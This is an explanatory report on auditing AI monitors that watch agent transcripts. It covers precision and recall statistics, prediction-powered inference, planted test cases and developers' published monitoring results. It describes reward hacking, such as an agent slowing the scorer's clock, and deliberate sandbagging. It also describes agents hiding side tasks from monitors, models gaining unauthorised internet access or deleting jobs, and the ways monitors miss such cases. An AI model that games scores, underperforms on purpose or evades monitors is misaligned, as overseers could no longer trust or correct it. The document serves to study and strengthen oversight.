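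METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published such a collection, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. These behaviours include reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms.

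MALT has few natural examples, with only 103 of reward hacking. METR produced the sandbagging examples mostly by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then used another model to delete mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. Real sandbagging may be much subtler. Because the transcripts were selected, the share of bad ones can't serve as a base rate, so researchers can use MALT to measure a monitor's detection and false-positive rates but not the precision it would have in use.

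Another 8,229 transcripts are only presumed benign, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That is about 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of natural reward-hacking examples. If they contain real misbehaviour, a flawless monitor tested on the presumed-benign set would appear to have a 6% false-positive rate. METR used only the reviewed transcripts for its own tests. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that reuses MALT, warns that noisier labels may make a source look harder to monitor even when misbehaviour in it is no harder to detect.

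METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of benign transcripts. Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent told to speed up a program instead made the scorer's clock run a thousand times slower, and the o4-mini monitor gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used METR's prompt to keep the results comparable. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, though a differently worded prompt might have worked. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent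 Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

OpenTools puts the burden at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio implies that about 3% of transcripts are real cases. In the invented month, only 0.2% of transcripts are real cases, so the same auditor would raise 49,900 false alarms and catch at most 1,960 real cases, or about 25 false alarms per catch.

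Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. This holds for common behaviours, because an estimate can be corrected for a known error rate without identifying which labels are wrong. Transluce's judges found that agents overstated their success in 34.7% of public sessions, and the behaviour would still be common if a few in every hundred sessions were false positives. But the 200 misses in the invented month are only 0.02% of unflagged traffic. An auditor with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly report about 50,000 misses, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on how precisely the developer knew that rate.

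### Several AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Asking more models helps only if they make different mistakes. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent transcripts. The correlation between models' errors was as high as 0.78 for pairs of Claude models and was 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. By the design-effect formula, two reviewers with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and three are equivalent to 1.17. Averaging models from different companies worked better than asking one model repeatedly.

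AI models had also produced the reference ratings, through a pipeline that had information on which failure the researchers had inserted. The researchers agreed with the pipeline's ratings on 99 of 100 transcripts they checked by hand, but they caution that a model may score well because it resembles the pipeline. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on whether the agent had cheated in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent. That suggests consistent judging, but both judges could still miss the same kinds of cheating.

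The worst case for a recall audit is an AI reviewer that overlooks the same cases as the monitor, because it would find few of the monitor's misses and the audit would overestimate recall. Hall and Thompson describe a related risk from METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

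### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses AI labels for volume and human labels to remove their bias. The AI labels every transcript, and people label a random subset of *m*. Let *Y* be 1 if people call a transcript real and 0 otherwise, and let *Ŷ* be the AI's label. The estimate is

θ̂ = (share the AI calls real) − (1/*m*) Σ (*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ), summing over the human-checked subset.

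Suppose the AI confirms 88.4% of the month's flags. People check 100 random flags and disagree with the AI on two, which it rejected but they consider real. The average of *Ŷ* − *Y* is −2%, so the estimated precision is 88.4% + 2% = 90.4%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance when the AI labels a separate set of *n* transcripts:

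V = *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + [(1 − θ)(1 − Sp) + θ(1 − Se) − (*a* − θ)²]/*m*.

Sensitivity and specificity now describe the AI, and *a* is the share of flags it calls real. When *n* is very large, only the second term matters, and it depends on how often the AI and the humans disagree. An estimate from the human labels alone would have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/*m*. A tuned version called PPI++ multiplies the AI's contribution by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance, so that a poor AI gets little weight.

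The table shows how many human labels each method needs to reach the same variance, as a multiple of the number needed without AI. The multiples are calculated as if AI labels were unlimited.

| Group | AI right on real cases | AI right on others | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags (90% real) | 98% | 98% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Flags (90% real) | 95% | 95% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Flags (90% real) | 80% | 80% | 1.94 | 0.83 |
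| Unflagged (0.02% real) | 90% | 95% | 237 | 0.997 |
| Unflagged (0.02% real) | 90% | 99.9% | 5.1 | 0.86 |
| Unflagged (0.02% real) | 90% | 99.99% | 0.60 | 0.42 |

A good AI reviewer cuts the human work on flags by about four-fifths. On unflagged traffic, an AI with a 5% false-positive rate saves 0.3% of the human work with PPI++, while plain PPI is far worse than ignoring the AI. The savings there become large only when the AI's false positives are rarer than the cases the monitor misses.

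### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI never has a larger variance than the Rogan-Gladen method. They also tested both methods on human votes about which of two chatbot answers was better, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The average 90% interval was 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. But the 41 to 49 human votes used in each test would alone give an interval about 0.25 wide, so these weak AI judges did not reduce the number of human votes needed.

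Lee and colleagues reached a similar result for seven AI judges on votes from the same website. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer beats human labels only if the true share is between about 6% and 94%. If the true share were 0.02%, a judge would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 5,000 to do so.

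Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because, unlike PPI, it stays unbiased when the share of real cases differs between the calibration set and the traffic, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. In a monitor audit, the developer can avoid this problem by drawing the human-checked subset at random from the month under audit, which makes PPI the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is more useful when the error rates come from an older or separate set. It then assumes that those rates also apply to the audited traffic, but an AI reviewer's false-positive rate on a developer's own traffic may be very different from its rate on METR's benchmark tasks.

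PPI can also support repeated checks. In simulations for GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, anytime-valid bounds detected a sudden rise in errors sooner when AI labels were added to human labels than with human labels alone. The error rate in those tests started at 30%, which is much closer to a common fault than to a rare missed case.

### Exact gates with AI labels

The usual PPI interval relies on the normal curve, so it has the same weakness as the Wald bound. If people and the AI agree on every checked flag, the estimated variance of the correction is zero. The auditor can instead use the AI to sort the flags into groups and apply an exact plan to the group that matters for the gate.

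Suppose an AI that is right on 98% of both real and false flags confirms 1,768 of the month's 2,000 flags. For precision to be 80% or lower, at least 168 of the confirmed flags, or 9.5%, would have to be wrong. If people check 30 random confirmed flags and find no errors, the auditor can rule out precision that low with 95% confidence. Only four of the confirmed flags are wrong, so the example monitor passes about 93% of the time. People check 30 flags instead of 112, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI being accurate.

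The same approach helps less with recall. An AI that recognised 90% of missed cases and wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless transcripts would be far better than the auditors tested on MALT. It would mark about 1,180 unflagged transcripts, and people reading all of them would find 180 missed cases. The limit for the transcripts the AI cleared would then be 270 misses, the same as for the low-scoring stratum in the stratified audit. The one-miss plan samples about 17,500 of the cleared transcripts, and the example monitor again passes 95% of the time. The total is about 18,700 human reviews, compared with 27,400 when people read the near-threshold stratum instead and 43,100 for a simple random sample.

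## Testing recall with planted cases

Most of the work in a recall audit goes into searching for missed cases, because they are rare in unflagged traffic. An auditor can avoid the search by using planted cases, which are transcripts made to contain bad behaviour, for example by instructing an agent to sabotage its task. The auditor runs these through the monitor and counts how many it flags.

### Why planting is cheap

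The auditor knows that every planted case is real, so each one tests recall directly and the plan for testing precision can be used unchanged. The auditor plants 112 cases and passes the monitor if it misses at most 15. A random search of unflagged traffic needs about 43,100 transcripts to achieve similar error rates.

The number of planted cases an auditor needs doesn't depend on prevalence. If agents misbehave half as often, a random search has to cover twice as many transcripts, but the auditor still needs only 112 planted cases. The auditor can also test the monitor on behaviour that has never occurred in the developer's traffic. Separate recall claims for ten flag types require 1,120 planted cases, compared with about 431,000 unflagged transcripts in a random search.

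Planted cases give no evidence about precision, because a monitor that flagged every transcript would catch them all. The developer still has to audit a random sample of natural flags, and for a 90% chance of passing both audits needs 135 flags and 135 planted cases, or 270 transcripts in all.

Someone also has to check that each planted transcript contains the behaviour. In METR's prototype test, SHUSHCAST, an agent works on a main task while trying to complete a side task without alerting a monitor. GPT-5 failed the side task in 9% of its runs, and some other models refused certain side tasks. METR therefore counts a run as uncaught only if the agent completed the side task. If 10% of an auditor's planted transcripts were harmless, a monitor with 90% recall that correctly ignored them would appear to have 81% recall, and would pass the 112-case audit only about 8% of the time.

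### When planted cases are too easy

The saving requires assuming that the monitor catches planted cases about as often as it catches the real ones the gate is about. The 95% confidence level does not cover errors in this assumption. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases should fail, but it passes 38% of the time if it catches 85% of the planted ones, and 91% of the time if it catches 90% of them. A larger audit makes this worse. With 1,000 planted cases, a monitor that catches 85% of them passes more than 99% of the time, whatever its recall on real cases.

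Planted cases are probably easier to catch than real ones in most tests today. METR found that agents in SHUSHCAST often acted conspicuously and sometimes discussed the side task openly. Recall can be much lower for behaviour meant to avoid notice.

The monitor should also get the same inputs in the test as in ordinary use. When METR hid GPT-5's reasoning from monitors, they caught 52% of its successful side tasks on average, compared with 80% when they had access to it. A test that includes the agent's reasoning will overstate the recall of a monitor that normally works without it.

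Planted cases go out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor's recall on transcripts from the older model may not carry over to the newer one. A developer that releases a new agent should use that agent to make new planted cases.

### Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for two monitors of the company's internal traffic. The completion-only monitor reads what the agent wrote at one step, including its reasoning. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads what came before. Some of the tests use SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks in which an agent attempts a hidden side task. The last column of the table gives the exact one-sided bound for each result where Anthropic states the number of cases.

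| Monitor | Test cases | Flagged | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Completion-only | Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Completion-only | SHADE-Arena, selected for stealth | 96% | – |
| Completion-only | SHADE-Arena, without direct discussion of the side goal | 97% | – |
| Completion-only | Synthetic single completions | 72% | – |
| Prompt-and-completion | Transcripts from an internal exercise | 5 of 5 | 55% |
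| Prompt-and-completion | Real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 5 of 7 | 34% |

None of the three small sets is large enough to open an 80% gate, which requires at least 14 cases even if the monitor catches them all. With so few cases, one transcript can also change which version of a monitor looks better. An earlier version of the prompt-and-completion monitor caught 4 of the 5 exercise transcripts and 6 of the 7 real ones, so the newer version looks better on one set and worse on the other.

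The completion-only monitor's 72% on synthetic completions is a different problem, because chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 72% and 96%. Anthropic doesn't give the sizes of these sets, but a rounded score of 96% requires at least 23 cases, and 72% requires at least 18. At those minimum sizes, the monitor would have missed 1 of 23 and 5 of 18. If all the cases were equally hard, there would be only a 4.8% chance that at least five of the six misses would fall among the 18 synthetic completions. With 100 cases in each set, the gap would be more than four times its standard deviation.

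Part of the gap may arise because the SHADE-Arena figures are for whole conversations, which can give the monitor several chances to raise a flag. A monitor that independently flagged each bad completion 72% of the time would flag 98% of conversations that contained three of them. Anthropic says another reason is that the monitor sometimes overlooks a bad action that the model considers in its reasoning and then rejects. The gate's rules have to specify in advance whether such a transcript counts as a real case.

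Testing more transcripts of the same kinds would make the 96% and 72% estimates more precise, but would not show which is closer to recall in ordinary use. That depends on the mix of real cases, which planted cases cannot establish, however many are used. If every real case resembled one of these two sets, overall recall would be above 80% only if fewer than two-thirds resembled the synthetic completions.

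Recall also depends on transcript length. On the MonitorBench Hard benchmark, the prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 87% of cases. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless transcript before each case, the figure fell to 63%. A developer whose agents work for hours should also test its monitor on long transcripts.

### Recall through the whole pipeline

All these figures describe the monitor's first decision. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

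In the April report's one small test of a later stage, Anthropic inserted the five exercise transcripts into a day's traffic. The second stage, which discards 95% of first-stage flags, passed on four of them. The exact lower bound on recall for four out of five is 34%. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the pipeline did not bring them to reviewers, probably because the second stage focuses on other risks. Anthropic also acknowledges that it regularly changes the filters without checking the effect on recall.

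Anthropic has since published more results in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes the first stage as mostly excellent. But in two tests, the second stage lost most of the true positives while cutting false positives by a factor of about 185. Recall after both stages was therefore below 50% in those tests, however well the first stage performed.

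Losses multiply from stage to stage. Suppose the invented developer's monitor reads only 95% of transcripts, and a filter and a human reviewer examine its flags:

| Stage | Real cases that get through | Cases left out of 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 95% | 1,900 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 1,710 |
| The filter keeps the flag | 80% | 1,368 |
| The reviewer recognises the case | 90% | 1,231 |

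Every stage gets at least 80% of cases through, but the pipeline catches only 62%. To reach 80% overall recall, four equally good stages would each need to get about 94.6% through.

This multiplication is valid only if the auditor measures each rate on cases that survived the previous stage. Suppose the auditor instead tests the monitor and the filter separately on the same full set of planted cases, and they pass 90% and 80%. Multiplying gives 72%, but the share that passes both could be anywhere from 70%, if they lose entirely different cases, to 80%, if the filter also loses every case the monitor loses.

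Testing the whole pipeline at once is simpler. The auditor plants 112 cases at the start of the pipeline, counts how many the reviewers escalate, and allows at most 15 losses across all stages. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may read them more carefully. Someone other than the reviewers has to keep a list of the planted cases so that they don't set off real investigations or count in the precision figures.

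The planted agents also need to run wherever real agents run. If the auditor gives transcripts directly to the monitor, the test will miss any gaps in the monitor's coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic the company sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would have only a 1 in 500 chance of reading any given bad exchange.

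GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. An outsider could multiply the three to estimate overall recall, provided that bad behaviour is no more common in the unmonitored traffic. GovAI also asks companies to report how long they take to detect an attack. High recall is less reassuring if reviewers learn of the sabotage a month later. GovAI also asks companies to make planted attacks similar to real ones, because otherwise the share that reaches reviewers is uninformative.

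### More scenarios, not more transcripts

Once a developer has written one scenario, an AI model can produce hundreds of versions with different file names and wording. Such versions form a scenario family, and a monitor that misses one will often miss the others. The design effect for related flags, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, applies here too, with *m* as the number of versions per family. If the correlation ρ within a family is 0.25, different sets of planted cases are worth this much as evidence about other scenarios:

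| Families | Versions of each | Planted cases | Equivalent independent cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 14 | 112 | 26 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 11,200 | 32 |
| 28 | 4 | 112 | 64 |
| 112 | 1 | 112 | 112 |

With eight families, producing a hundred times as many transcripts adds the equivalent of only six independent cases. The equivalent number of independent cases cannot exceed the number of families divided by ρ, however many versions the developer makes.

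Existing test sets are small by this measure. SHUSHCAST has six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR calls the set's small size and lack of diversity an important limitation. MonitorBench Hard has 20 cases, which Anthropic ran three times each. A score of 87% corresponds to 52 of 60 runs, and the lower bound would be 77% if all runs were independent. If the three runs of a case always had the same result, the evidence would be closer to 17 of 20 cases, with a lower bound of 66%.

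The auditor should write a long list of scenarios before the test, draw 112 at random and make one transcript from each. The binomial plan is then valid for the monitor's average recall over the list, however much recall differs between scenarios. The list should come from somebody who did not build the monitor, because its builders are likely to think of the same scenarios they designed it to catch. If the builders later use some of the planted cases to improve the monitor, the next audit needs new scenarios, because new versions of the old ones would be too similar to those cases.

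A monitor can have high average recall across scenarios and still miss every planted case in one family of scenarios, so the most severe behaviours need separate tests. Pooling flag types can hide failures in the same way.

The list must also give each scenario a weight. Equal weights are simple, but a developer can also weight scenarios by how often it expects them to occur or by how much harm they could do. The weights define the recall that the audit measures, so the developer and the auditor must agree on them before seeing any results.

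### Comparing two detection channels

Some real cases are found without the monitor, for example through employees' reports or security logs. The auditor can check how many of these the monitor also flagged. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Let *n*₁ be the number of real cases the monitor flagged, *n*₂ the number a second channel found, and *m* the number both found. If the two channels find cases independently, the estimated total and the monitor's estimated recall are

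N̂ = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*, recall = *m* / *n*₂.

Suppose the second channel finds 112 real cases in the invented month, and the monitor flagged 101 of them. Estimated recall is 90%, and the estimated total is 1,800 × 112 / 101, or about 1,996, close to the true 2,000. The auditor can apply the usual plan and pass the monitor if at most 15 of the 112 lack a flag. Using real cases avoids the question of whether planted ones are realistic, but the auditor has to assume that the cases the second channel finds are no easier for the monitor to catch than the ones it misses.

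Employees' reports probably violate this assumption. Suppose a month has 1,000 obvious cases and 1,000 subtle ones. The monitor flags every obvious case but only 200 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 60%. Employees notice 100 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor has flagged all 100, so its estimated recall is 100%, with an exact lower bound of 97%. The formula gives a total of 1,200 cases, which leaves out the 800 that neither the monitor nor the employees found.

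GovAI makes this objection to OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports. The perfect result is as consistent with this situation as with excellent recall. The comparison would be more informative if employees had missed some cases for unrelated reasons, such as being on holiday. A failure would also have been informative, because a monitor that missed obvious cases would clearly have a problem.

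Comparing two AI systems raises the same difficulty. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, which differs from recall if the classifier raises false alarms or misses the same cases as Claude. Self-assessment also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so those methods did not provide a complete list of the real cases.

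A second channel is more useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an agent outside the company's monitoring that deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff discovered it because of the deletion, without needing a transcript. Such damage can reveal a gap in coverage, but not sabotage that leaves everything apparently working.

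A check against known incidents can also fail to measure recall, because there are too few incidents or because staff knew about them before the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search for models that had gained unauthorised access to outside systems found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and they then found a fourth incident. A much wider scan found all four again. Four out of four gives a lower bound on recall of only 47%. Even that bound assumes the incidents were a fair test, and staff already knew about all four when they began the wider scan.

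Even a few independently discovered cases can show that planted ones are too easy. In April, Anthropic's prompt-and-completion monitor caught 97% of SHADE-Arena attempts by agents that reasoned before acting. It caught only five of seven real transcripts, many of which had been found by other means. If it also caught 97% of real cases, it would miss two or more out of seven less than 2% of the time. Seven transcripts that staff chose for the test are too few to estimate recall, but the result is a good reason not to use the 97% figure at a deployment gate.

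## What developers' published reviews can support

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from monitoring real traffic, so the figures don't depend on whether planted cases are realistic. Most of them describe how much traffic the monitors cover and how much they flag. A deployment gate depends on how often the flags are right and how many real cases the monitors miss, and the published reviews provide much less evidence about these.

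### Flag rates and coverage at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it checked and its prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 1%. Both rates are far above the one or two flags per thousand transcripts that Pistillo and colleagues give, so the flags may have been counted at different stages.

Precision can't be calculated from a flag rate either. If the invented developer's monitor flagged 1% of the month's transcripts, it would produce 10,000 flags. With 2,000 real cases in the month, at least 8,000 flags would be false, so precision could be at most 20%. With 9,000 real cases, it could be as high as 90%.

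The share of traffic that Anthropic's monitors read also varies enormously. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists these rates (a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work as an agent):

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---:|
| Output with reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Completion-only | 100% |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% |
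| Actions with possible impact, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt-and-completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt-and-completion | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt-and-completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads everything the completion-only monitor flags.

A low sampling rate matters less when misbehaviour continues over many exchanges. If an agent misbehaves in ten exchanges and the monitor reads a random 25% of exchanges, it reads at least one of the ten 94% of the time. At a rate of 0.2%, it does so only 2% of the time. These figures slightly understate the monitor's chance of seeing the misbehaviour, because it also sees what came before each exchange and may notice an earlier bad action.

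Estimating the total number of bad exchanges requires weighting the findings, as in a stratified audit. Each case from the 25% sample stands for 4 exchanges, and each case from the 0.2% sample stands for 500. If reviewers confirm ten bad exchanges in the first sample and one in the second, the estimated totals are about 40 and 500, but a 90% confidence interval for the second total runs from about 26 to 2,400.

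Cases from the 0.02% sample can't be reliably weighted because the sample's coverage is inconsistent. thezvi also quotes Anthropic as saying that it excludes some non-coding work from offline monitoring, and weighting can't correct for traffic that had no chance of being sampled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the gaps are probably smaller now.

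### The 50 transcripts people read each week

At Anthropic's pace of about 50 transcripts a week, the 112-flag precision audit would take just over two weeks. The recall audit would take more than 16 years, or about seven years if an accurate AI reviewer sorted the unflagged traffic first.

However, the 50 transcripts are not a random sample of flags. They come from the flags that survive the second stage, and Anthropic explains that a summarisation tool selects the most concerning actions from those. This is a sensible way to find serious incidents, but it means the transcripts can't be used to measure the monitor's precision.

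Suppose a filter in the invented pipeline discards 95% of the 2,000 flags and keeps the 100 that look most alarming. Reviewers read all 100 and find that 99 are real cases. The monitor's precision could still be anywhere from about 5%, if every discarded flag was false, to almost 100%, if every discarded flag was real. The reviewers can't narrow this range by reading more of the flags that survived the filter, because they have already read them all.

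The developer could fix this with little extra work by reserving ten of the 50 weekly reviews for flags drawn at random before the filter is applied. It would have the 112 flags it needs after about 11 weeks. For the example monitor, about 100 of those flags would be real cases, so the developer could also use the sample to estimate how many real cases the filter discards.

### OpenAI's thousand alerts

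In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of internal agent runs and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is at most one alert per 10,000 runs. The company could easily audit the precision of these alerts. If the claim covers only those 1,000 alerts, the finite-population correction reduces the standard plan from 112 flags to about 100.

The two figures are consistent with almost any recall. Suppose there were ten million runs and every alert was correct. Recall would be 100% if only those 1,000 runs contained moderately serious misbehaviour, but 5% if 0.2% of all runs did, as in the invented month, because there would then be 20,000 real cases.

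OpenAI also said that it had not detected any real examples of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. How reassuring this is again depends on the monitor's recall. If there were two such cases, a monitor that catches 80% of them would have only a 4% chance of missing both, while a monitor that catches 1% would have a 5% chance of missing every case even if there were 298.

### Anthropic's review of contractor traffic

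One of Anthropic's reviews comes much closer to a proper stratified audit. The company pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for these conversations, a setting meant for internal use disabled the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The setting also turned off flag logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the original transcripts.

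The company had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Many came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. Staff then read some of the flagged transcripts:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
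| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor traffic | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning that the information could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

The division of work is reasonable because staff read all 62 transcripts of the most suspicious kind, flagged conversations about dangerous biology that nobody had asked the contractor to have. The result for this group therefore has no sampling error, and the only risk is that readers misjudged something.

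The red-teaming result is weaker. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had contained concerning misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all 5.2% of the time. If 35 had, the chance would have been 4.8%. The review therefore supports the claim that at most 34 of these transcripts (9%) contained concerning misuse, with 95% confidence.

That is enough to show that such misuse was uncommon among the red-teaming transcripts, but for biological weapons even a few cases could matter. To rule out four or more cases, staff would have had to read 199 of the 378 transcripts and find none. They could also have read the remaining 348, which would have taken seven weeks at the monitoring team's pace of 50 a week.

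The red-teaming group, which staff only sampled, could also have included a real threat actor's conversations. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in a footnote that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. The 30 sampled transcripts provide no evidence about the 757 from Anthropic's own teams, because those were not eligible for the sample.

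Staff read 92 transcripts, all of which Sonnet 5 had flagged, so their review doesn't establish the scan's recall. Any cases the scan missed would be among the unflagged transcripts, and randomly sampling those would hardly help. Suppose the 133 million exchanges made up 10 million transcripts, and the scan missed ten cases of serious misuse. A random sample of 43,000 unflagged transcripts would have only about a 4% chance of including at least one of them.

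The red-teaming exercises offer a better test because they can serve as planted cases. Anthropic could list, without using the scan, the exercises in which somebody tried to obtain harmful biological information. The share of those exercises that Sonnet 5 flagged would measure its recall for that kind of conversation. If the list contained at least 112 exercises, Anthropic could apply the usual plan.

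Anthropic also argues that the gap did little harm because significant help with developing weapons would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most of these conversations were short. That argument doesn't depend on the scan having high recall, but sampling transcripts can't test it. Anthropic took the discovery of the gap as a sign of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

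### The search through 481 million transcripts

A search can also miss cases if it leaves out the relevant transcripts. Anthropic at first missed the fourth of its incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems for this reason. The July 2026 scan that found the other three covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on a search by AI agents, which left out a set of transcripts. Staff found the fourth incident, which dated from January, after adding that set.

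The wider search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. They included non-cyber evaluations, reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) and subagent logs. A first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 1.9% of the transcripts to Claude, which found no new incidents of similar or greater severity.

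A relatively small correction to the list of transcripts, made before the large search began, revealed the fourth incident. The incident was not among the original 141,000 transcripts, so no sample of them, of any size, could have included it. An auditor should therefore check the list of transcripts against an independent record, such as the billing data for every model run, before calculating a sample size.

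The wider search is good evidence that no large group of similar incidents was missing from the original list, but it can't rule out a few more. Claude reviewed only transcripts in which the first stage found signs of internet access, and it may have misjudged some of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than four incidents remained, people would have to read a random 53% of the transcripts that the search had cleared, or about 250 million, and find no incidents.

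Anthropic tested its newer offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to misjudge the transcript as posing no risk to anyone. The wider search found that incident, so its review did not make the same error there. But staff already knew about the incident, and a similar transcript that nobody knew about would be a harder test.

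The incidents are also too few to certify a safeguard. Anthropic calculated that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous autonomous actions, would have stopped two of the three main incidents. That result gives an exact one-sided 95% lower bound of 13.5% on the share of such incidents they would stop. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, which raises the bound to 37%.

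The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic had disclosed by then went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

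### Conditions for release

Anthropic has already made releases depend on safeguards. It withheld Claude Mythos 5 from general release and instead released Claude Fable 5, the same model with broader blocking classifiers, once the classifiers were ready. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

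Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic also delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks, and that Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Whether progress is satisfactory is a judgement, and two well-informed people could disagree about it after seeing the same test results.

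Filters that block misuse by customers serve a different purpose from monitors that watch a developer's own agents, but both have precision and recall. Requiring filters to "improve" is weaker than setting a threshold, because a poor filter can improve and still be poor. Checking for improvement also requires a different audit, one that compares two versions of the filter.

Suppose the old filter catches 90% of planted cases and the new one catches 95%. An auditor who tests each version on a separate random set needs about 470 cases per version for a 90% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence. If the auditor runs the same cases through both versions, and the new version catches everything the old one does, about 160 cases are enough, because the test needs just five that only the new version catches.

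Anthropic's main safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's (2026) summary of changes to the policy describes several layers of safeguards, including real-time classifiers and slower monitors that examine output afterwards. The summary gives no minimum precision or recall for any of them, and no confidence level or sample size.

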